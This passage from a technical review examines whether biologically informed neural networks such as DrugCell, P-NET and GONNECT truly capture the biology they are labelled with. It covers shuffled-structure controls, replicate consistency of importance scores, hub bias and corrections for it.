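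For paclitaxel, the DrugCell study also tested a common alternative method of choosing drug combinations. This method compared gene activity in the 25 most sensitive and the 25 most resistant cell lines and found 125 genes that differed, many of them involved in cell division and RNA processing. Drug combinations based on those pathways did not improve on paclitaxel alone. DrugCell therefore outperformed the alternative, although the comparison covered one drug and a handful of combinations.

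A larger experiment used CRISPR, a technique for disabling chosen genes. For each of three drugs (trametinib, olaparib and nutlin-3), Kuenzi and colleagues disabled the drug's main target together with each of 176 cancer-related genes in a line of breast cancer cells. For each drug, they took the five highest-scoring subsystems that contained at least three of the 176 genes. These subsystems all ranked in DrugCell's top 1%. The researchers compared up to five genes from each with genes from five randomly chosen low-scoring subsystems.

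For trametinib and olaparib, disabling the drug's target along with a gene from a high-scoring subsystem killed significantly more cells than the comparison did. The comparison genes also came from a collection chosen for its role in cancer, so they were not irrelevant genes. For nutlin-3 there was no significant difference. Kuenzi and colleagues write that they expected this, since nutlin-3 activates the protein p53 and disabling the p53 gene does the opposite. The explanation is sound, but it means the nutlin-3 arm couldn't properly test the prediction, so the experiment is better described as two successes in two informative trials than as two in three.

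The subsystems that DrugCell scored highly for etoposide included those for PI3K and ERK signalling. In an existing database of drug combinations, etoposide was synergistic with a drug against each pathway in most of the cell lines tested. It wasn't synergistic with bortezomib, whose target belongs to a subsystem that DrugCell hadn't selected. Disabling genes in a lung cancer cell line gave a matching result. Cells that lost both etoposide's target and a core gene of either pathway fared worse than cells that lost only one gene. Pairing the target with APC, a gene from an unselected subsystem, didn't have this effect.

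The same database, which covers 583 drug combinations in 39 cell lines, allowed a test without hand-picked examples. For each of the 25 drugs it shared with DrugCell, Kuenzi and colleagues took the five highest-scoring subsystems and paired the drug with all others that target a gene in any of those subsystems. This gave 75 pairs expected to be synergistic. They used the five lowest-scoring subsystems to select 70 pairs that should not be synergistic, and 76 other pairs formed a second comparison group. The pairs expected to be synergistic had clearly higher synergy scores than either of the other groups.

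This result is respectable and hard to attribute to selective reporting. But the procedure used a score and a list of genes, not a subsystem's name or even its activation under the second drug. If drugs against growth signalling combine well with most other drugs, any method that favours growth-signalling genes would do well on this test.

DrugCell agreed only modestly with earlier knowledge. For 60 drugs, researchers had already published mutations that predict the response across cancers. The known genes appeared in DrugCell's top subsystem for 4 of these drugs and in its top ten subsystems for 14. Kuenzi and colleagues point out that DrugCell predicted the response better than the earlier markers for 56 of the 60, and they present its other subsystems as new pathways worth investigating. Some may well be new pathways, and the better prediction is a reason to investigate them. Until someone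 does, an unfamiliar subsystem could as easily be a statistically useful combination of genes as a mechanism.

### Tumours in mice and patients

Kuenzi and colleagues also applied DrugCell to a public collection of 399 human tumours grown in mice. Tumours that DrugCell classed as sensitive to a drug took 2.19 months to progress, compared with 1.58 months for the others. The difference is highly statistically significant but amounts to less than three weeks.

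They then used the subsystem scores for six drugs to predict which combinations would work in these mice. The area under the curve was 0.75, meaning that the score ranks a randomly chosen effective combination above a randomly chosen ineffective one three times out of four. One success combined abraxane, a form of paclitaxel, with gemcitabine. Doctors were already giving the two together for pancreatic cancer, so a specialist could have named the pair without DrugCell.

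The study of patients used trial data on 221 people with metastatic oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer. They had received a hormone-blocking drug with either everolimus, which inhibits a growth protein called mTOR, or ribociclib, which inhibits CDK4 and CDK6, two proteins that drive cell division. Patients whom DrugCell predicted to be sensitive to at least one of these types of inhibitor survived for 48.2 months, and the rest for 33.6 months (p = 0.018).

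Mutations in the gene AKT1 were more common among the patients predicted to be sensitive, but they didn't predict longer survival by themselves. Patients with a mutation lived for 35.8 months and those without one for 43.1, a difference that could be due to chance. DrugCell's predictions therefore depended on more than whether AKT1 was mutated.

The high-scoring subsystems made biological sense. PI3K signalling was prominent for the mTOR inhibitors and CDK activity for the CDK4/6 inhibitors, and subsystems related to the oestrogen receptor appeared for both. However, the survival figures test only the network's output, so they are not evidence for these interpretations of the subsystems. The figures also don't isolate the response to the drugs, because all the patients were treated and the group predicted to be insensitive had more mutations in genes such as RB1 and PTEN, which might shorten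 survival under any treatment.

### Adding false connections on purpose

Most analyses of biologically informed networks concentrate on selected pathways. Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) set out to correct this in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*. They worked with LEMBAS, a network that predicts the activity of transcription factors (proteins that turn genes on and off) from the signals a cell receives. Its units represent signalling molecules instead of ontology terms, and signals can travel around loops. As in DCell, a connection exists only where a database records one.

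To test whether training would correct false wiring, they added 100 random connections to the database's network, trained the result, and compared the weights of the false connections with those of the recorded ones. If the false connections ended up with small weights, training had in effect removed them. They repeated this for 50 networks in each of nine conditions, one for each combination of three datasets and three strengths of the penalty on large weights. Two datasets contained the responses of macrophages, a type of immune cell, to signalling molecules. One of these covered 23 experimental conditions, and the other covered 59 molecules, each with and without a bacterial component that stimulates immune cells. The third dataset was artificial, generated by a version of LEMBAS with known weights.

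The result is a ratio called the relative residual area (RRA). For a set of connections, Nordenstorm and colleagues plot the fraction of weights whose size is below each value and take the area above the curve. On an ordinary scale, that area equals the average size of the weights, so

RRA = average size of the false weights / average size of the recorded weights

An RRA of 0 means that the false connections have shrunk to zero. An RRA of 1 means they are as strong as the recorded ones, and above 1 they are stronger. If the false weights averaged 0.12 and the recorded ones 0.20, the RRA would be 0.6.

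The RRA was below 1 in seven of the nine conditions and lowest for the artificial data. The two exceptions were in the larger macrophage dataset, at the weak and medium penalties. The medium penalty also gave the best predictions for that dataset, so a researcher who chose the penalty by predictive accuracy, as is usual, would have got a network that didn't weaken its false connections relative to the others.

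Nordenstorm and colleagues also set individual weights in the trained networks to zero and recorded the largest change in the output. Small weights generally had little effect and large ones had more, so a weight's size is a reasonable guide to its influence. This comes closer to the intervention test than anything in the DrugCell experiments. But it removes a connection instead of setting a unit to a chosen value, and nobody blocked the matching interaction in a macrophage to see whether the effect was the same.

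With the artificial data, the learned weights could be checked against the true ones. Networks with a lower RRA tended to be closer to the truth, but the correlation was only −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The macrophage data have no true weights for comparison, but connections with more support in the scientific literature tended to have larger weights, which is encouraging but indirect evidence.

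The study doesn't compare the activations of hidden units with measured pathway or protein activity, so it can't show that the units track what they are named after. Nordenstorm and colleagues call good performance on their test "a necessary, but insufficient, requirement" for trust in such models. They note that a network could perform well while also pruning many genuine connections, as long as it pruned the false ones more. Weakening a false connection makes a unit's name more accurate by reducing the influence of molecules that don't belong to it, but the molecules that do belong to it may still take part in other processes.

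### How much do repeated successes count?

The Ideker Lab interprets its networks more confidently. On its web page *VISABLE MACHINE LEARNING*, it writes that inspecting them can "reveal the molecular and cellular events responsible for each prediction". Kuenzi and colleagues add the practical argument that the etoposide subsystems gave them something to reason about and led them to experiments that worked, whereas a black box would have given them only a number.

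Defenders can go further and point out that scientists often accept things they can't observe directly because predictions based on them keep succeeding. Geneticists believed in genes, on the evidence of breeding experiments, decades before anyone knew what genes were made of. By the same reasoning, if experiments suggested by a unit named "ERK signalling" keep giving the results we would expect if the unit represented ERK signalling, at some point it becomes unreasonable to deny that it does.

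This reply is correct in principle, but its strength depends on how often the experiments would succeed even if the unit did not represent its process. Suppose a prediction succeeds 80% of the time if the unit represents its process, and 60% of the time if the unit is only a useful mixture of signals from the same genes. Each success then multiplies the odds that the unit represents its process by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. One success is weak evidence, but ten independent successes multiply the odds by about 18. If the prediction would also succeed 80% of the time for a mixture, each success multiplies the odds by 1, so even a hundred successes are no evidence about what the unit means.

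The DrugCell experiments are weaker evidence that the units mean what their labels say than defenders of the labels need. They acted on genes that belong to a high-scoring subsystem, and those genes are the same whatever the subsystem's neurons compute. For example, a researcher who used the unit labelled "labyrinthine development" to find a partner for trametinib would have arrived at genes in the MAPK cascade, and the experiment might well have worked. That success wouldn't have shown that the unit represents the growth of a placenta.

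The choice of score adds some uncertainty too, because another score might have selected other subsystems and led to other experiments. The Ideker Lab's *OPEN PROBLEMS IN VISIBLE LEARNING (DCELL AND DRUGCELL)* includes a project to find the most reliable way of interpreting these networks and to compare RLIPP with alternatives such as saliency maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the network.

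Estimating how often a unit with the wrong meaning leads to the right drug requires networks whose units are known to be wrong. Kuenzi and colleagues had ten such networks, permuted-structure controls that kept DrugCell's hierarchy but assigned genes to subsystems at random. They used these controls only to compare accuracy for individual drugs, which didn't differ significantly from DrugCell's. If the controls' subsystem scores had nominated drug pairs as successfully as DrugCell's did, the 75 pairs would be no evidence for the names, and if they had done much worse, the case for the names would be considerably stronger.

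## Does the network need the true structure?

The ten networks that Kuenzi and colleagues wired with random gene assignments are permuted-structure controls. To run such a control, a researcher shuffles the connections in a network's mask, trains the shuffled network on the same data, and compares its accuracy with the original's. If the two predict equally well, the ontology's particular connections added nothing to the accuracy. A comparison with an ordinary, fully connected network can't show this, because that network also has far more weights. Ideally the shuffled network differs from the original only in its biology, but how close it comes depends on the shuffling method.

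### What a shuffle preserves

In the example with four genes and two pathways, pathway A contains genes 1, 2 and 3, and pathway B contains genes 3 and 4, so the mask has five of eight possible links. The loosest shuffle puts five links in random positions, which might leave pathway B with one gene or gene 4 with no pathway. A stricter shuffle keeps the size of each pathway, so A gets three random genes and B gets two. The strictest of these three also keeps the number of pathways each gene belongs to.

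| What the shuffle preserves | Possible masks in the example, including the true one |
|---|---|
| Total links (5) | 56 |
| Genes per pathway (3 and 2) | 24 |
| Genes per pathway and pathways per gene | 3 |

A program can carry out the strictest shuffle by repeatedly swapping the ends of two links. For example, if gene 2 is linked to pathway A and gene 4 to pathway B, the swap links gene 2 to B and gene 4 to A. Every gene and pathway keeps the same number of links. The program rejects any swap that would duplicate an existing link, and continues until little of the original grouping remains.

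Preserving the number of pathways per gene matters because a few genes belong to a great many pathways. In PathDNN, a network that predicts drug response, genes belong to 8.4 pathways on average, but the median is 3. If a shuffle preserved only the size of each pathway, most genes would have 3 to 14 links, and the highly connected genes would lose their extra links. Those genes may well be the ones that matter most in disease, since researchers have studied them most. If the true mask beat such a shuffle, the reason might be the extra links it gives important genes rather than how it groups genes into pathways.

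Researchers also have to choose which links to shuffle. Shuffling the links between genes and pathways gives each pathway unit the wrong genes. Shuffling the links between pathways leaves the lowest units with the right genes but connects them to the wrong broader pathways, so "DNA repair" might feed into "digestion". The names of the broader units then no longer match their inputs.

A researcher can also shuffle the units' names and leave the mask alone. This doesn't change any weights or predictions, so it can't affect accuracy. It is useful only for tests that compare the units with something outside the network.

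### Fifteen networks with true and shuffled pathways

In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) applied the control to 15 published networks. They had listed 20, but five lacked usable code or data. Most of the 15 are built on Reactome or KEGG, and they predict outcomes such as cancer survival, drug response and Alzheimer's disease. The 15 do not include DCell or DrugCell.

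For each network, they trained the true and shuffled versions 20 times each, every time on a random 80% of the samples, and tested them on the other 20%. As they formally describe it, the shuffle preserves the total number of links and the number of genes in each pathway, but not the number of pathways each gene belongs to. They took settings such as the learning rate from the published code or tuned them on the true version, which if anything favoured the true pathways.

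The table gives the average scores. AUC is the area under the curve. The C-index is the chance that a network correctly ranks two patients by survival. R² is the share of variation that the predictions explain. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the network finds with the share of its findings that are right. Higher is better for all four.

| Network | Measure | True pathways | Shuffled |
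|---|---|---|---|
| PASNet | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| MiNet | C-index | 0.650 | 0.652 |
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| Multi-scale NN | Accuracy | 0.660 | 0.659 |
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 (gene links), 0.887 (pathway links), 0.892 (both) |
| PathCNN | AUC | 0.745 | 0.746 |
| PathGNN | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| BINN | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.958 (gene links), 0.937 (both) |
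| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| AutoSurv | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| GraphPath | Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.878 (pathway links) |
| Pathformer | F1 | 0.609 | 0.614 (gene links), 0.587 (both) |

No network performed significantly better with its true pathways than with shuffled ones, and three (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN) performed significantly better with the shuffled ones. This happened even though the true versions had two possible advantages, since the shuffle removed the special position of highly connected genes as well as the true pathways.

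The true and shuffled versions may still differ even where the difference wasn't significant. PASNet's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.067 between runs, so an advantage of 0.01 could easily have gone unnoticed. But if true pathways gave a small, consistent advantage, the true version should score higher in most of the 15 networks. It scored higher than every shuffled version in four and lower than every shuffled version in seven. It tied in two, and in the other two it scored above one shuffled version and below another.

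The three wins for shuffled pathways are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 20 runs reuse the same samples in different splits, so they are not independent, and a standard significance test overstates how certain the difference is. The differences are small, between 0.005 and 0.013. For MPVNN, the average combines large differences in both directions. Shuffling the pathway lowered its C-index from 0.710 to 0.598 for liver cancer but raised it from 0.651 to 0.746 for colorectal cancer. MPVNN is built on a single signalling pathway, so one shuffle can change it a great deal.

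The result from a single shuffle might also have been due to luck. Caranzano and colleagues therefore made 30 more shuffles for each of five networks (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and trained each shuffled version 20 times. The average scores were similar to those from the original shuffle. This rules out luck in the original shuffle for DeepKEGG, but MPVNN and PathDNN were not tested this way.

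For BINN, which classifies patients from protein measurements, shuffling only the gene links raised accuracy by 0.014. Each test set held about 39 of the 197 samples, so this is little more than half a sample per test. Shuffling the links between pathways as well lowered accuracy below that of the unshuffled network. P-NET and Pathformer also scored lowest when their pathway links were shuffled, but GraphPath showed the opposite pattern. Something in the upper part of the hierarchy may help slightly, but none of these differences was significant.

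Besides its pathway units, PINNet has a parallel, fully connected part that receives all the genes. If a shuffled mask blocks a useful combination of genes, the network can still compute it there. Equal scores with the true and shuffled masks are therefore weaker evidence about the pathways in PINNet than in a network without such a bypass.

Caranzano and colleagues removed the most informative genes step by step to test whether a few of them had made prediction so easy that the pathways had nothing to add. Accuracy fell, but the true and shuffled versions remained comparable at every step.

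### Is it the sparsity?

Caranzano and colleagues attribute the benefit of pathway masks to sparsity, the share of possible connections that a mask removes. Most of the masks they examined remove 97% or more. PASNet, for instance, has 4,359 genes and 574 pathways. Connecting every gene to every pathway would take 2.5 million weights, but PASNet's mask leaves 28,171. The dataset has only 464 samples, and a network with millions of free weights can fit the quirks of so few patients without learning anything that applies to new ones.

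Sparsity could plausibly explain why a random mask works as well as a biological one, but the shuffling experiments don't establish this. They show only that any benefit from the masks doesn't depend on the biology. To show that sparsity produces the benefit, a researcher would have to compare the shuffled networks with fully connected ones on the same data.

Caranzano and colleagues tested whether the sparsity of biological pathways is especially good for a network. For the same five networks, they trained versions with random connections at sparsities from 60% to 99% and compared them with the level that the pathways impose. Another level did significantly better in BINN and DeepKEGG, and the pathway level was about as good as the best in the other three. The researchers compared the levels on the test data, which overstates how well the best-scoring level performs, and they recommend choosing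 the sparsity on separate validation data. Even so, the results give no evidence that a pathway database has the ideal number of links for a neural network.

### The same genes without the right pathways

Caranzano and colleagues also report that true pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretability. They based this on importance scores for the input genes in four networks.

- In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes contributed significantly to the prediction in both the true and the shuffled version (p < 0.001 in each).
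- In DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important features were known tumour-related genes with true pathways, and 20 with shuffled ones.
- In BINN, the two versions' rankings of the inputs had a correlation of 0.56.
- In PASNet, the correlation was 0.4.

The DeepKEGG result suggests that a pathway network's list of top genes would be about as good without the pathways, so finding familiar disease genes at the top doesn't show that the pathways led the network to them. The correlations are harder to interpret. Caranzano and colleagues call 0.4 moderate to strong, but whether it is high depends on how well two copies of the true network agree with each other, and that agreement may be far from perfect.

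However, an input gene means the same thing in the real and shuffled versions, because the experimenter measured it. The comparison therefore shows which inputs matter but doesn't test what the hidden units mean. Caranzano and colleagues couldn't compare PathCNN's importance scores between the two versions, because the scores apply to whole pathways and a shuffled "pathway" no longer corresponds to any real one.

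They suggest that the hidden units of pathway networks may combine several unrelated signals and so fail to match the biology. This hypothesis could explain the equal accuracy, but they didn't examine the units.

### Where the true ontology helped

*From Latent to Blatant Space* (Lieftinck, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports a different result. Lieftinck built GONNECT, an autoencoder for the gene activity of tumours. It has 623 units named after Gene Ontology terms, and it compresses the activity of 1,000 genes into 109 numbers, one for each term in the top layer. Lieftinck trained and tested it on 9,797 tumour samples of 32 cancer types.

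Lieftinck tried the ontology in the encoder, in the decoder and in both. For each arrangement, he also trained a shuffled version, GONNECT-R, using the strict method of swapping links. The program made 100 times as many swaps between each pair of layers as there were links. Swapping preserves the number of links into and out of every unit, so GONNECT-R is a better control than a network that preserves only the size of each pathway.

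The true ontology gave a lower reconstruction error than the shuffled one in all three arrangements, averaged over five trained copies of each, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the network's performance, at least in this task. With the ontology in the encoder only, GONNECT reconstructed the data about as well as a fully connected network, which had roughly 3 million weights compared with GONNECT's 10,000.

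The true ontology probably helps here because the network has to rebuild 1,000 genes from 109 numbers, which requires using the patterns in which genes rise and fall together. Genes in the same process often do this, so a unit that receives them can summarise them in one number. Summarising a random set of genes in one number loses more detail, because those genes are less likely to rise and fall together. A network that only has to predict whether a patient survives can ignore most of the variation in these genes.

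Lieftinck also measured how well the 109 numbers separated the cancer types. The shuffled networks appeared slightly better at this than the true ones, although their scores varied a lot between copies. So whether the true structure helps depends on the measure, even within one network. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and a network can improve at that without placing tumours of the same type closer together.

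The ontotype, DCell's forerunner, lost almost all its predictive power when its developers randomised the ontology. But the ontotype only counts the deleted genes under each term and has no trainable weights between genes and terms. If the ontology puts a gene under the wrong term, the count for that term is wrong and nothing can correct it. A neural network can give the misplaced gene a small weight or use it in some other way, so it should depend less on the right structure.

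The published comparisons for DCell itself don't isolate the effect of the true ontology. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* describes DCell's accuracy as comparable to that of an unconstrained network, but that network differs from DCell in its number of connections as well as its biological structure. The Ideker Lab reports significant gains over earlier approaches, but those differ from DCell in their whole method. Comparing DCell with a version built on a shuffled ontology would isolate the effect.

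### When the grouping of genes can matter

A small calculation shows why a network may not need the right groups. Suppose that each deleted gene lowers growth by a fixed amount, whatever else is missing, and that the units simply add up their inputs. In the network with pathways A and B, the total effect of gene j on the output is then

v_A M_Aj w_Aj + v_B M_Bj w_Bj

where M is the mask, w is the weight from the gene to a pathway, and v is the weight from the pathway to the output. As long as gene j has a link to at least one pathway, training can give this sum any value. Every mask that connects all four genes can therefore represent the same predictions, and it makes no difference which genes share a pathway.

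The grouping does matter when genes interact. Suppose genes 1 and 2 can replace each other, so that growth falls only when both are missing. To detect this, some unit has to receive information about both genes. Pathway A receives both under the true mask. After the swap that moved gene 2 to B and gene 4 to A, no pathway unit does, and an output that only adds A and B can't represent the interaction. In a deep hierarchy, a unit for a broader term would still receive information about both genes, so a shuffle would make the interaction harder to learn but not necessarily impossible.

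*Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (2025), by P-NET's developers, examines which datasets suit such a network. They created artificial data with controlled sample size, signal strength and type, and feature sparsity. (A sparse feature is zero for almost every patient, such as a rare mutation. This is unrelated to the sparsity of the mask.) Small samples, weak signals and especially extremely sparse features limited performance. P-NET also relied more on linear signals, in which effects add up, than on nonlinear ones.

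If that preference holds for real data, it would help explain the results of Caranzano and colleagues, since the grouping of genes is unimportant for a linear signal. DrugCell's results are consistent with this explanation. Its median correlation for a single drug was only 0.02 higher than the 0.35 that Kuenzi and colleagues got from elastic net, a form of linear regression with no hierarchy. The difference was statistically significant but leaves little accuracy for the hierarchy to account for. The inputs are also sparse. The median cell line has mutations in 73 of the 3,008 genes, and the same combination of mutations rarely occurs twice.

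The true structure would be most likely to matter for DCell, which was trained on millions of examples, many of them double deletions that reveal how genes interact. Testing a shuffled version of DCell would therefore be more informative than testing another shuffled network trained on a few hundred patients.

P-NET's developers also added inherited variants to the tumour mutations in real prostate cancer data. This didn't improve prediction, but they report that it improved the ranking of genes and the interpretation of the model. They evidently, and rightly, treat accuracy and interpretability as separate, although a better ranking of genes is again a result about the network's inputs.

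### What a difference in accuracy can prove

When true and shuffled networks predict an outcome equally well, the true structure adds no detectable predictive information for that outcome, amount of data and type of network. The units can still be meaningful. A unit that receives only DNA repair genes might closely track DNA repair activity, even if a random set of genes predicts survival just as well. Survival may depend on something that many different sets of genes reflect, such as how fast the tumour is dividing.

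A network's accuracy doesn't show that it has captured the real biology if a shuffled network is equally accurate, because the shuffled network's unit for "DNA repair" may have no repair genes beneath it.

It would be more encouraging if the true structure performed better than a shuffled one, since that would show that the ontology groups genes in a way that is useful for the task. But a useful group can still have a misleading name. In GONNECT's encoder, the units for "cholesterol metabolic process", bile acid metabolism and the regulation of blood clotting all distinguished liver tumours from other cancers. Lieftinck points out that this agrees with known biology, because the liver is central to all three processes. The result would be the same, however, if all three units detected liver tissue. They would then help to reconstruct the genes that are active in the liver, so the true ontology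 would perform better than a shuffled one, even though none of the units measured how active its own process was in a particular tumour.

### Comparing the units themselves

A stronger control would keep the shuffled networks but compare their hidden units instead of their accuracy. This requires independent measurements of some of the named processes. Lieftinck considers it an important limitation that there is no ground truth for a process's activity, but partial measurements exist. Kuenzi and colleagues had most of what the test requires, including protein data and ten shuffled networks. For a unit named "DNA repair", the test could work as follows.

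1. Train several networks with the true mask and, say, 100 with masks shuffled by swapping gene links. In each shuffled network, the unit called "DNA repair" keeps its name, its layer and its number of genes, but receives different genes.
2. On samples that played no part in training, calculate the correlation between the unit's activation and measured DNA repair. Ignore the sign, which is arbitrary.
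3. Compare the correlation in the true networks with those of the 100 units that have the same name and the wrong genes.
4. Within each true network, calculate the correlation between measured DNA repair and every other unit. This amounts to shuffling only the names.

Suppose the true unit has a correlation of 0.50 and only two of the 100 shuffled units correlate as strongly. The right genes then clearly matter to what the unit represents. But suppose 60 of the 500 other units in the true network also reach 0.50. A fair comparison would exclude any that are parents or children of "DNA repair", because they share its genes. If most of the 60 remain, the measurement probably reflects something general, such as how fast the cells grow, and "DNA repair" is no better a name for this unit than for dozens of others.

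The true unit also has an advantage before training, because it receives the repair genes. The test therefore also needs to compare the trained unit with the same unit before training, when its weights are still random, or with a count of mutated repair genes. If either also reaches a correlation of 0.50, the name describes the unit's inputs, and training has not made the unit track DNA repair any better. If the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.35 during training, learning to predict the outcome has made the unit track DNA repair less well.

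## Do the units keep the same importance when the network is retrained?

A biologist who tests the highest-scoring pathway in the laboratory is assuming that the same pathway would score highest if the network were retrained. Retraining can give a different result because the starting weights are random and depend on a number called the random seed. Researchers create a replicate network by changing the seed and training again on the same data. Replicates usually predict about equally well, but their importance scores may rank the units differently.

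### Why the ranking can change

In the example with four genes, gene 3 belongs to both pathways. Suppose that deleting it lowers growth by 0.6, that the other genes have no effect, and that the units simply add up their inputs. The network then predicts growth perfectly whenever

(effect through A) + (effect through B) = −0.6

One replicate might send −0.5 through A and −0.1 through B, while another sends −0.1 through A and −0.5 through B. A looks five times as important as B in the first replicate and one-fifth as important in the second. Neither replicate has any prediction error left, so more training on that error wouldn't make them agree. Over many replicates, A's share would shrink as B's grew, with a correlation of −1.

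Fortelny and Bock (2020) demonstrated this problem in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*. The hidden units of their networks stand for signalling proteins and transcription factors instead of ontology terms, and a connection exists where a database records that one molecule regulates another. Signals in a cell travel from a receptor on the surface to the genes, but the network works in the opposite direction, using the measured activity of the genes in a single cell to make a prediction about the receptor.

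To score a unit, Fortelny and Bock raised and lowered its activation a by a tiny amount, ε = 0.001, and recorded the change in the predicted probability p:

importance = |average of p(a + ε) − p(a − ε)| / 2ε

They ignored the sign, which is arbitrary.

They then simulated 2,000 cells and doubled or halved the activity of selected genes in half of them, so they knew which units should matter. When one unit was informative, the scores identified it correctly. When two redundant units were connected to informative genes, the scores still separated both from the uninformative units. But over repeated trainings, the scores of the two redundant units had a correlation of −0.79, so when one scored higher, the other tended to score lower. A researcher who trained the network only once could have concluded that one of them mattered much more than the other.

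This kind of redundancy is common in biology, where one protein often regulates another by two routes. Ontologies add more, because a gene can belong to many terms and a broad term may contain few genes beyond those in its largest child term.

### Two uses of dropout

Fortelny and Bock used dropout to make the scores of redundant units more consistent. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. When unit A is zero, only unit B can carry the signal, so training strengthens B as well. With 30% dropout on the hidden units, the correlation between the two redundant units rose from −0.79 to 0.99.

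The improvement was smaller but still clear in real data on 1,735 cells, where the network predicted whether an experimenter had stimulated the T cell receptor, the molecule these immune cells use to detect foreign material. Adding 10% dropout raised the median correlation between the scores of two replicates from 0.737 to 0.912. It barely reduced accuracy, with the median area under the curve (AUC) falling from 0.984 to 0.982.

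They also applied dropout to the inputs in another simulation, where three hidden units each received several informative genes and three others received only one. Ordinary training gave both groups similar scores, presumably because one informative gene was enough for the prediction. Dropping random inputs during training made any single gene less reliable, and the units with several informative genes then scored clearly higher.

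But dropout changes the network as well as the scores. If one unit is "DNA repair" and the other "cell division", dropout makes each more likely to carry the other's usual signal. The scores may then agree because the two units have become more alike, which would reduce their purity. Fortelny and Bock tested whether the scores were consistent, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Another approach is to remove the redundancy. Selby and colleagues describe ParsVNN, which prunes redundant connections during training and predicted drug response better than DrugCell with a simpler structure. Pruning could leave a single route for each signal. But if two routes are equally good, the one removed might depend on the starting weights, so a pruned network needs replicates too.

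### Why well-connected units score high

The few highly connected units in a biological network are called hubs. Fortelny and Bock found that hubs tend to get high importance scores even when the data give no reason to prefer them, a problem often called hub bias.

They showed this with control inputs, artificial data in which every input predicts the outcome equally well, so only the wiring could explain differences between the units' scores. In their simulated network, unit A received signals from two lower units and unit B from eight. B scored higher than A, and both scored higher than the ten units beneath them.

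A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If each lower unit passes on a change of 0.1, the sum entering A changes by 0.2 and the sum entering B by 0.8. Training adjusts each outgoing weight in proportion to the activation it carries, so the outgoing weight of a hub like B will also tend to grow faster.

With some scoring methods, it is easy to see that a unit's importance depends on the network's wiring. *Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data* calculates importance by multiplying the absolute weights along each path through the network and adding up the products. The products can't be negative, so an additional path can't lower a unit's total.

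Fortelny and Bock trained one set of replicates of their T cell network on real data and another on control inputs, then compared each unit's scores in the two sets. After correction against the controls, the scores highlighted several known regulators of T cells, including the protein complex NF-κB. But ZAP70, a signalling protein next to the receptor at the top of the network, had the highest possible score with both real data and control inputs. Its position alone would have produced that score, so the score gave no evidence for or against its importance in these cells.

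They also trained networks with shuffled connections. These generally predicted less well than the true network, unlike most of the shuffled networks that Caranzano and colleagues tested. Before correction, however, the shuffled networks' top scores included about as many known T cell regulators as the true network's, even when the training data were the artificial control inputs. Known regulators can evidently score highest without any help from the experimental data. After correction, the true network was among those with the most known regulators in their top scores, and the shuffled networks that matched it had the scores most similar to its own.

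### Fifty replicates of P-NET

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) applied these tests to P-NET, the prostate cancer network, in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*. P-NET's published code contains two fixed seeds, 234 and 20080808. Running it reproduces the published scores but doesn't show how much they depend on those seeds.

They therefore trained P-NET 50 more times with different random seeds. The replicates were about as accurate as the published network, and many units kept similar scores, but the scores of others changed considerably. In each of the two highest layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the replicates. This change is small, but it affects the units readers are most likely to remember.

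The results for DTox, a network that predicts whether chemical compounds are toxic, were much less consistent. Correlations between the importance scores of different replicates ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, two replicates rank the units in nearly opposite order, so retraining could almost reverse a ranking published from a single DTox network. Redundancy alone seems unlikely to produce such a strong negative correlation. More likely, the scores of many units changed sign together, and comparing the absolute scores would be a simple way to check.

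To measure hub bias in P-NET, Esser-Skala and Fortelny made the inputs perfectly predictive. They gave every gene a mutation and extra copies in all the metastatic samples (those from cancers that had spread), and neither in the other samples. The units' scores still differed, and the differences were similar across replicates. The highest-scoring units scored much higher with real data than with these artificial inputs, which suggests that the data mattered for those units. Further down the ranking, many units scored as high or higher with the artificial inputs.

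Their other control kept the inputs unchanged but shuffled which patients were labeled metastatic, so the network could learn only chance patterns. Its AUC on new patients was close to 0.5, no better than guessing, yet the importance scores were again similar across replicates.

| Training data | AUC on test patients | Correlation with the scores from real data |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictive inputs | close to 1 | 0.25 |
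| Real inputs, shuffled labels | close to 0.5 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.48 means that about 23% of the variation between units in P-NET's scores could be predicted from networks that had learned nothing about which cancers spread.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute this to the wiring. A unit's score correlated strongly with its reachability (the number of units and inputs from which a signal can reach it) and its betweenness (the number of shortest paths that pass through it). P-NET adjusts its scores for each unit's direct connections, but that doesn't solve the problem, because a pathway with two direct children may have hundreds of genes further down.

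The wiring may be only part of the explanation. Shuffling the labels leaves the mutations unchanged, and a gene mutated in many patients gives the network more opportunities to fit random labels than a gene mutated in a single patient. The perfectly predictive inputs remove these differences between genes. This could partly explain why the scores from shuffled labels resemble the real ones more closely than the scores from perfectly predictive inputs do.

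### Correcting the score: AR, TP53 and MDM4

Averaging over replicates reduces the variation from random starting weights. If the replicates vary independently, the average of 50 varies about one-seventh as much as a single score, since √50 is about 7. Hub bias remains because it shifts a unit's score in the same direction in every replicate.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny removed part of this bias with a differential score:

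D(u) = average score of unit u with real labels − average score of unit u with shuffled labels

Before subtracting, they adjusted the scores so that every network had the same distribution of values. Otherwise, networks that produced larger scores in general would have distorted the comparison.

Suppose unit X has an average importance of 0.8 with real labels and 0.6 with shuffled ones, while unit Y has 0.6 and 0.1. X ranks first by the uncorrected average, and training thousands more replicates wouldn't change that. Subtracting the shuffled average gives differential scores of 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y, so Y ranks first after the correction.

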